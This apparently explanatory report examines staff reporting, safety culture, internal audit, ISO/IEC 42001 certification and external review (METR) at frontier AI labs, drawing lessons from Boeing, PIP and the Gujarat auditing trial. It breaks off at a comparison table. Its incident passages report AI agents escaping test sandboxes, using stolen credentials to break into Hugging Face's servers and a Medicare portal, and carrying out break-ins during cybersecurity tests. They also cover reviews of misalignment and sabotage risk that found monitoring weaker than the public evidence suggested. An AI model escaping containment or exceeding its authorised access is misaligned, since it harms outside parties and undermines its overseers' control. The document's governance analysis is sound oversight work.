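People writing the closed notes would still know that the notes could be opened after an incident. Device makers were in much the same position, since courts could obtain their audit reports, but many still thought the exemption worth keeping.

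## Whether staff report problems

A management review can miss problems that staff don't report. An internal auditor can count overdue evaluations from the logs, but can't learn from them that an engineer thinks a test was too easy or that a team has stopped reading its monitoring alerts. Staff often don't report such problems if they expect to get in trouble or expect nothing to change.

### Culture and procedure

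The idea of a safety culture comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. In 1991 it defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make nuclear safety issues an overriding priority and give them the attention they deserve.

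At first the group mainly blamed Chernobyl's operators for breaking rules, but in 1992 it put more weight on the reactor's design. Tests at another Soviet plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power, and nobody had fixed this by 1986. Stricter discipline in the control room would not have removed a flaw that people elsewhere already knew about.

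The psychologist James Reason divided safety culture into five parts in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*:

- In a reporting culture, people report errors and near misses, including their own.
- In a just culture, the organisation doesn't punish honest mistakes but does punish recklessness, and everyone knows where the line is.
- In a flexible culture, decisions in an emergency pass to whoever knows most, whatever their rank.
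- In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from reports and acts on them, even when that means large changes.
- In an informed culture, the people in charge know the current hazards, largely because the other four parts work.

The pump company's procedure, by contrast, requires the technician to weigh the liquid and write down the reading. Suppose a pump passes but makes an odd noise, and the form has no box for that. Mentioning the noise may delay a shipment and annoy a supervisor. If the technician says nothing, they have still followed the procedure perfectly, and an auditor reading the file will find nothing wrong.

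Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that "blame is the enemy of safety" and warns that finger-pointing can distract people from how an accident happened. An organisation can still name one person to answer for each commitment and keep a just culture, because it can hold people to account without punishing every error. It can protect an executive who discloses a missed test and discipline one who hides it, provided it has told executives in advance that it will do so.

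### What routines do to judgement

Quality managers hope that procedures will eventually produce a safety culture. Reason likewise argued that an organisation can build one piece by piece by persisting with practical measures, in a passage that an expert panel on Boeing later quoted in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. He added that sudden conversions after a bad accident rarely last. On this account, a technician who records every reading starts to notice the strange ones, reports one, sees a manager act on it, and reports the next one sooner.

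The opposite account is that routines replace judgement, because a technician who has filled in the form feels that the thinking is done. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes organisations that perform risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk. Among other things, it recommends that organisations reward "curmudgeons", people who criticise everything.

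Interviews support both accounts. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) reports that interviewees described incentives such as bonuses for documents describing hazards that people later identified. But a consultant in the same study complained that some organisations analyse hazards mainly to placate newer staff. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) finds that a structured hazard analysis could help build a safety culture, but that a company must already value safety before it will pay for the analysis. In one of its scenarios, an analyst has too little time before launch to review a dataset, and the product has a poor safety filter as a result.

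None of this evidence establishes cause and effect. A plausible guess is that staff keep reporting problems if they see what happens to their reports. An engineer who flags a weak test has some reason to flag the next one if the team explains within a week why it disagrees. If nobody responds, the engineer learns that staff are only expected to file the form.

### Whether AI has hazards that people can practise on

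In *Safety culture for AI is important*, a 2023 post, the researcher David Manheim doubted that AI companies could build a safety culture the way other industries had. Most such cultures rely on routines, such as checklists and exercises, that deal with known hazards. People also pay more attention to a risk when they meet it constantly or would suffer from a failure themselves, as pilots would. Manheim argued that most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on somebody else, so staff have little to practise such routines on.

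Manheim also saw obstacles in the disagreement within AI about what the risks are and in the field's habits, which come partly from academia, where few researchers consider the dangers of their work, and partly from startups that prize speed. He still saw promise in risk analysis, audits and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but he expected audits to help most in companies that already cared about safety.

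The claim about rare hazards now looks partly out of date. In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. In OpenAI's case, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a swarm of agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Another OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal in June.

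An agent leaving its sandbox is a known hazard, and a lab can practise for it. A drill can measure how long staff take to cut the agent's network access and contact the owner of the server it entered. Before each evaluation, staff can use a checklist to check whether the sandbox has any route to the internet.

Manheim's point about who gets hurt still holds, because the break-ins affected Hugging Face and an Australian agency more directly than the engineers who ran the agents. Staff who have dealt with thirty harmless escapes may handle the next one better, or they may stop seeing escapes as alarming. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the second process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Kroll and colleagues point out that some people at NASA and its contractors knew beforehand that the shuttle's rubber seals could fail.

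### Boeing

Boeing had far more extensive formal systems for quality and safety than any AI lab. An American aircraft manufacturer needs a production certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and must keep an FAA-approved quality system. Boeing also had a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards and controlling risks. It began the safety system in 2016 under a settlement of 13 enforcement cases, Manufacturing Dive reports, and changed it after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

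Congress then required a review by an expert panel, which convened in March 2023. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews and met employees at six company locations. In February 2024 it issued 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

Boeing's written safety management procedures followed the international and American frameworks, and the company had adopted Reason's five parts as its model of a "positive safety culture". But the panel found that Boeing had put those parts into practice in an inadequate and confusing way. The procedures kept changing, employees had trouble telling the safety measurements apart, and senior managers saw the safety culture differently from the people below them.

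Interviewees, including Boeing employees who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf, doubted that the reporting systems would protect them. Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees to shield them from interference. The panel thought this had helped, but still saw room for retaliation through pay and the rankings that affect who goes on furlough. According to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*, the panel also thought confusion about the safety programmes might discourage people from reporting. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps but had more work to do.

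Interviews can show that people were afraid, but not how many problems went unreported as a result. The panel also wasn't instructed to investigate particular accidents.

On 5 January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, a cover that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, traced the cause to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* explains that workers there had opened the plug without making the required removal record, which should have ensured that someone put the bolts back. None of the technicians who specialised in these plugs was at work at the time, according to Manufacturing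 Dive. Workers closed the plug without securing the bolts, and nobody carried out a quality inspection.

The accident fits the panel's finding about confusing procedures better than its finding about retaliation. The missing record doesn't prove that anyone kept quiet out of fear, and NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* blames how the company prepared and supervised its workers. It also criticises the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" failures in how it handled removed parts. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that Boeing make clear when workers need to create a removal record.

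It also exposes a weakness in any system that relies on records. An AI engineer who switches off a filter for an afternoon's test and doesn't log it creates the same gap. If only a log entry would trigger retesting, nobody retests the model, and an auditor who samples the log won't find the change. The lab depends on the engineer or a nearby colleague to mention it.

### Anthropic's reporting channel

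Anthropic has a policy specifically for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report under their own names or anonymously. AIWI, which analysed an earlier version, notes that anonymous reports go through an outside tool called NAVEX and that research partners and evaluation organisations also seem able to use the channel. By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but staff can choose another recipient.

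In its current framework, Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, take proportionate corrective action if the evidence supports the report, and document its findings. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company notifies the board promptly instead of waiting for the quarterly update, and may also tell the public. It also promises to protect people who report problems from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

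In March 2026, Anthropic posted a revision that added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is useful because people are often unsure. An employee who thinks a release skipped a required test can ask about it without accusing anyone. If they are told that the officer decided the policy didn't require the test, they know whose judgement to challenge.

Anonymity protects staff poorly when only one or two people could have known the facts, which is common in a small evaluation team. The channel also covers only breaches of the policy, so when Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in February 2026, staff could no longer report a failure to pause as a breach. Other company policies and statutory whistleblower protection cover some other complaints.

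This scope leaves out complaints as broad as Jacob Coxon's. Coxon, who had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote publicly that both companies cared more about beating rivals than about safety. He was objecting to the companies' whole strategy, which a form for policy breaches isn't designed to handle. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed such a warning. The public posts alone don't show whether they felt safe enough to speak or had given up on persuading anyone internally.

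### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but had not disclosed the specific reasons by 9 October. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

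The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the company was still writing its rules for such investigations while this one was under way. They deny leaking a story about a new model to the press. They also say Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material with other companies.

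Wang's case is the most relevant to a just culture. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. If that account is complete, and if this was why OpenAI fired her, the company punished her for an honest mistake that she had reported herself. Colleagues who believe this have a reason to stay silent about their own mistakes. If the account leaves out something serious, OpenAI would find it hard to correct the impression without publicly discussing a former employee's conduct.

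A lab needs to punish people who leak secrets, because stolen details of a frontier model could be dangerous. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, but staff may become afraid either way. The three wrote that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess where the line is. People who have to guess will probably be overcautious, and could tell an outside evaluator less than the rules allow.

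That would undermine a commitment OpenAI made in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Even with that access, evaluators rely on staff to tell them which logs are worth reading. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep the commitment and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could easily meet the second request even if it was right to fire all three employees. The fear of a chilling effect is reasonable, but nobody has published a measurement of whether staff now report less.

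### What the EU code and ISO 9001 ask for

Two recent documents try to make culture a requirement. The first is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission's summary, Measure 8.3 requires providers to promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. "Balanced" presumably rules out reflexive refusals as well as recklessness.

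The code gives examples of a healthy culture. Leaders explain the safety framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions about risk. In anonymous surveys, staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it. Staff use the internal channels, and the company acts on what they report. The company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. These are only examples, so a company could probably skip the survey and still argue that it complies, but they give an auditor more specific things to check than whether the culture is healthy.

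The second document, the new edition of ISO 9001, puts more emphasis on quality culture. The 2025 draft called for top management to promote a quality culture and ethical behaviour, and for organisations to make staff aware of both. An auditor can easily confirm that the chief executive gave a speech and that staff attended a training session. Boeing would probably have passed that check, since it had adopted a model of safety culture.

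### Indicators a lab could track

The NTSB concluded that a company needs accurate, ongoing data on its safety culture before it can successfully build a safety management system into its quality system. A lab could begin with four measures.

| Indicator | Why a good figure may mislead | Why a bad figure may mislead | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff each quarter | More things went wrong, or staff filed trivial reports to meet a target | Fewer things went wrong | Compare reports with failures that auditors or monitoring software found separately |
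| Share of reports that changed a decision | Staff speak up only when certain, or managers count tiny changes | Staff honestly raised many false alarms | Have an outsider read a sample of rejected reports |
| Pay, promotions and departures of reporters after a year | Only people with secure positions dared to report | A few ordinary resignations distort a small group | Compare them with similar colleagues over several years |
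| Anonymous survey of willingness to report | Staff doubt the anonymity, or the unhappiest have left | People answered just after a dismissal or a scandal | Separate out the teams closest to the risk, and ask people who leave |

The check on the first measure is worth the effort because the number of reports can rise without staff reporting a larger share of problems. Suppose a search of the logs finds 20 occasions when someone switched off a filter without approval, and staff had reported five of them. A year later the search finds 40, and staff had reported ten. Reports have doubled, but staff still report only a quarter of the cases found. The estimate, however, covers only failures that leave a trace in the logs.

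Retaliation is hard to detect when few people report problems. Suppose 12 people report problems in a year and three leave. That is a departure rate of 25%, compared with perhaps 15% for the whole company. But if each person had an independent 15% chance of leaving, three or more of the 12 would leave about 26% of the time without any retaliation. A lab would need several years of data or a review of each case. It also can't follow the careers of people who reported anonymously unless someone outside the company knows who they are.

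A company-wide survey average can hide a small team whose members are afraid to report problems. Suppose 92% of a lab's 1,000 staff say they would report a safety problem. If the share among its 40 evaluators then fell to half, the company-wide figure would drop only to about 90%, and few managers would react. Publishing the evaluators' results separately would reveal the problem, but if a team had only six people, a manager could guess who gave which answer. An outside firm could hold the raw answers and release results only for groups of ten or more, combining small teams that do similar work.

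## Internal audits, outside audits and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Surveys and reporting channels work only if staff choose to speak up. Auditors can find problems that nobody has mentioned, as the pump company's auditor did by pulling forty records and noticing a lapsed calibration. What they find depends heavily on who chooses them and which records they may open.

### An audit team that answers to the board

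ISO 13485 requires internal audits at planned intervals and forbids auditors from auditing their own work. A pump maker can comply by training someone from the packing department to audit the test bench twice a year. That person may do the job well but still reports to the same managers as everyone else.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses the term in a more demanding sense, to mean a permanent team that reports to the board of directors instead of the executives and evaluates whether the company's risk management works. Outside directors work part-time and learn about the company mostly from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account, for instance by pointing out flaws in the method behind it.

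Schuett suggests several ways to examine a lab's dangerous-capability tests. Auditors could look at how the lab decides what to test for, since it could miss a dangerous capability that it doesn't test for. They could sit in on discussions of the results, where people who want to release a model may play down a worrying score. They could also try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would help the board judge how far to rely on the tests. To find out whether staff follow the safety framework or treat it as a formality, they would attend meetings, hold interviews and read files. The internal audit team could also receive reports from whistleblowers, because it is independent of management but still part of the company, so confidential details could stay inside the company.

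Schuett concedes that executives often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and nobody had yet developed a method for this kind of lab audit. Audits also cause delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessments, which could have added weeks or months. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though companies with good audit teams may already have been better run.

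When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit team. The EU code of practice now gives labs a reason to create one, since the arrangement it presumes to be adequate includes a head of internal audit or someone similar. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the policy doesn't specify who carries out the reviews or whether the reviewers report to the board. If the Responsible Scaling Officer's own staff do the reviews, they may find many problems, but they would be reviewing their boss's work.

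### How a company earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

An outside certifier doesn't work for the company's managers, although they choose it and pay it. For AI, the main standard that certifiers use is ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. According to Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, it adds an annex of controls to the clauses that management system standards share. Certification goes roughly like this:

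1. The company writes a scope statement, which names the products and activities that its AI management system covers.
2. It assesses the risks of the AI systems in scope. Separately, it assesses how they could affect individuals, groups and society.
3. It compares its planned measures with the 38 controls in the annex, which deal with matters such as training data, documentation and the life cycle of an AI system. In a "statement of applicability" it lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out the rest.
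4. It runs the system for a while and holds an internal audit and a management review.
5. In the first stage of the outside audit, the certifier reads the documents and decides whether the company is ready.
6. In the second stage, auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. It must deal with any major nonconformity before it gets the certificate.
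7. The certificate then follows the same three-year cycle as one for ISO 9001, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

The first step, setting the scope, largely determines which problems can be found in the later ones. Suppose a lab limits the scope to its chat product. Its risk assessment lists wrong answers, leaks of customer data and offensive text. The auditors pick twelve recent changes to the product and confirm that someone assessed each one, so the lab rightly passes. The auditors have no reason to look at the lab's research division, which is training a much larger model and letting agents based on it run experiments overnight.

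A wider scope would help, but the lab would still choose its own controls. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page about the company's own certificate, notes that the standard doesn't mandate specific AI controls. An impact assessment that covers society could include the risk that someone uses a model to help start a pandemic. The auditors would then check that the lab had assessed this risk by its own method and acted on the result, but they would not decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

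A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers. It builds on the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which already bar certifiers from certifying systems they helped design. It also requires that audit teams understand AI systems and how companies develop them, and that certifiers allow enough time for such complex audits. Accreditation bodies can check certifiers against it. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced in March that it was the first to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, British and Dutch bodies. But an auditor who understands AI well enough to follow a lab's procedures may still be unable to judge whether the lab's bioweapons test was hard enough.

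### Which parts of the labs hold certificates

CEPA, a policy research centre, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Meta and xAI are not on its list. The certified companies differ in how much they disclose about what their certificates cover.

| Company | Date | What the company or CEPA describes as certified |
|---|---|---|
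| Amazon Web Services | November 2024 | Four services at first: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | "Our AI management system", with no scope in the announcement |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, then Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| Google | By 2026 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| OpenAI | By 2026 | On CEPA's list, with no scope |

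The certificate scopes in this table list only products, where they list anything. None mentions training runs, staff use of unreleased models, or catastrophic risk. A product's management system may well cover how the company trained the model, since the annex includes development and data, but a buyer would have to read the scope statement to find out. Google's certificate for the Gemini app, for instance, is not evidence that Google DeepMind follows its safety framework.

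The scope of Anthropic's certificate is the least clear. In its announcement of 13 January 2025, Anthropic (2025) described the certificate as independent validation of "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks", and said it built on the Responsible Scaling Policy. That doesn't mean the auditors checked compliance with the policy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the certificate without a scope. Anthropic's help pages list it among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, which suggests a product scope but doesn't prove one. The company offers the certificate through its trust portal, so a large customer could settle the question by asking for it.

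It is also hard to say how common these certificates are. In a survey by BSI, which sells the audits, 26% of organisations reported "taking steps to align" with the standard, but a company can do that without being audited. CEPA calls the certificate AI's first global trust mark, but warns that it doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

### How PIP passed its audits

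Readers can at least see a narrow scope on the certificate. It is harder to deal with a company that deceives its auditors, as the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did, with consequences for patients in Europe.

Under the European rules of the time, PIP needed approval of its quality system from a notified body, a certifier designated by a government. It hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel but filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. According to statements in the French criminal investigation, staff hid the unapproved materials before the auditors arrived and kept records indicating that PIP used the approved gel.

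French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons noticed unusually frequent ruptures. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that the company had not bought enough approved gel for the implants it sold. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but that it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.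 The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from a notified body that failed in those duties.

The ruling is a defensible reading of the directive, but the audit it describes is weak. A certifier that investigates further only when it has grounds for suspicion will rarely do so if the company prepares what the certifier sees. The EU has since required notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to each device maker at least once every five years.

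PIP's invoices were useful evidence because they were created for another purpose. AI labs have similar records. If a lab reports that it spent 500 hours testing the filters on every version of a model, its computing bills and job logs should show those tests running on the right versions and dates. A lab could fake these records too, but it would have to do so consistently across systems that other teams use every day.

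### What changed when auditors stopped depending on their clients

TÜV Rheinland was the victim of a fraud, and nothing in the *Schmitt* ruling suggests that it took part. Auditors can also deliberately ignore problems, because their clients pay them and can replace them. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. The plant chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They left about half under the usual arrangement and changed four things for the others:

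- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant could not withhold it.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors had chosen them to show compliance.

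Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more honestly only where the new rules applied, which suggests that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants, and the heaviest polluters accounted for most of it.

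The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because the plants got all four together. The trial also had two advantages that AI audits lack. Anyone with the right instrument can measure the particles in a chimney again the next week, and a regulator was ready to punish the worst offenders.

Even so, ISO/IEC 42001 certification resembles the usual arrangement in Gujarat more than the new one, because the company picks and pays the certifier. The comparison is a little unfair, since accreditation bodies do some checking of their own. Randomly assigning auditors to frontier labs would be difficult because few organisations can do the work. Paying auditors from a central fund and repeating some of their measurements look more feasible. For example, a second evaluator could rerun a tenth of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, and a large gap between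 the results would be worth investigating.

### Anthropic's yearly check on procedure

Three kinds of outside review probably examine a lab's safety commitments more closely than a certificate for its products does. The most limited is the yearly third-party review that Anthropic commissions under its policy. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Such a reviewer could check whether the August Risk Report went promptly to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with the internal criticism attached, whether at least 200 employees received the full text, and whether the company investigated each report of a breach. Outsiders can verify almost none of this. An ordinary audit firm could do the work, because it requires patience and access more than knowledge of biology.

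Anthropic first made this commitment in October 2024, so about two reviews should have taken place by now. Anthropic doesn't promise in the policy to publish them, and the updates on its policy page up to late May 2026 include no results. A clean result would reassure people, though a list of small failures might reassure them more because it would show that the reviewer had checked.

The company has published shortfalls that it found itself. Besides the late evaluations and the missing safety buffer, it reported in October 2024 that it had replaced the specified test of autonomy without updating the policy, though it considered the policy ambiguous on whether an update was required. It also admitted that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A procedural reviewer would probably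 notice the replaced test. The missing techniques are easier to overlook, because the lab did run its evaluations and only someone who knows how to test models would realise they were too weak.

### What METR found in the Risk Reports

METR reviews the argument itself. Its series on Anthropic began with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review, the same problem TÜV Rheinland had with PIP.

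METR's May 2026 review shows how detailed this work can be. METR found the February report's argument about automated research inadequate. It noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative. It also objected that the sample was small and that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied partly on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model.

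The two reviews of the August report differ mainly in how much information METR had. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data in addition to the report.

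| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Automated research |
| Anthropic's rights | Could veto or redact; made no redactions | Could redact non-public information |
| Agreement | Risk probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low |
| Disagreement | The report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then |

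In October, the reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report. They concluded from these examples that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The November disagreement directly concerned a commitment, because crossing a threshold changes what a lab is supposed to do. It followed from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and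 its overall rate of progress. The timing doesn't prove that METR's review caused the announcement.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and when redactions hide so much that outsiders couldn't judge the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets the second condition.

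METR's reviews have two practical weaknesses. The November review appeared 113 days after the end of the period the Risk Report covered, long after it could have informed decisions about those models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster, although METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and what METR concluded from it, but they have to trust METR's judgement.

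### Whether METR is independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues against extending that trust very far. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

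Under the conflict-of-interest rules in Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company. The same applies to the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation, who also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The rules allow friends and former colleagues. A stricter rule might leave nobody to do the work in such a small field, but friendships could still bias a review.

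The comparison with banks is weak because, as Gyges points out, a bank can't send its supervisor away. METR's record suggests independent judgement, since it has repeatedly told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But METR had little to lose by being candid then, and it may face a harder choice if a finding threatens a major release.

Access has improved since the October review. According to Akinai Kanehiro's Japanese news report on METR's access at Anthropic (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun receiving company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

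Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and identified three break-ins by its models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. Staff found the missed transcripts because they had to give METR a complete set. An internal auditor could have required the same, if Anthropic had one with enough authority.

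### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding system. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. They could interview staff and see training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records.

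The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At the first AI Assurance Level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risk across the organisation. At AAL-3 auditors take less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out deception on any matter that would change their conclusions. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

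By these descriptions, the October review looks like AAL-1. The November review and METR's new access are closer to AAL-2, at least for the risks they cover. Detecting the problem with PIP's implants would have required an audit near the top of the scale, or at least one that included checking invoices.

Several parts of the proposal address problems that the Gujarat trial exposed. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also recommend a public "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. An audit's findings would lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change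 to the model. A three-year certificate with one visit a year is poorly suited to a product that may change every week.

Many of the people behind the proposal work for METR or other organisations that could carry out such audits. This gives them expertise and a stake in more auditing.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values outside checks but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies seldom make claims about loss-of-control risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Her objection applies strongly to a claim such as "catastrophic risk is low", but much less to "we tested this version before release", which an auditor could already check. Labs could therefore begin with audits of whether they did what they said, while researchers debate how to assess risk, as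 long as nobody presents passing such an audit as showing that catastrophic risk is low.

### One failure under four reviews

The reviews differ most in the failures they would let through.

| Review | Could find what the others may miss | Would probably let through |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 audit | Everyday lapses in a certified product, such as changes that nobody assessed or complaints that nobody followed up | Anything outside the scope, and weak tests that staff ran as written |
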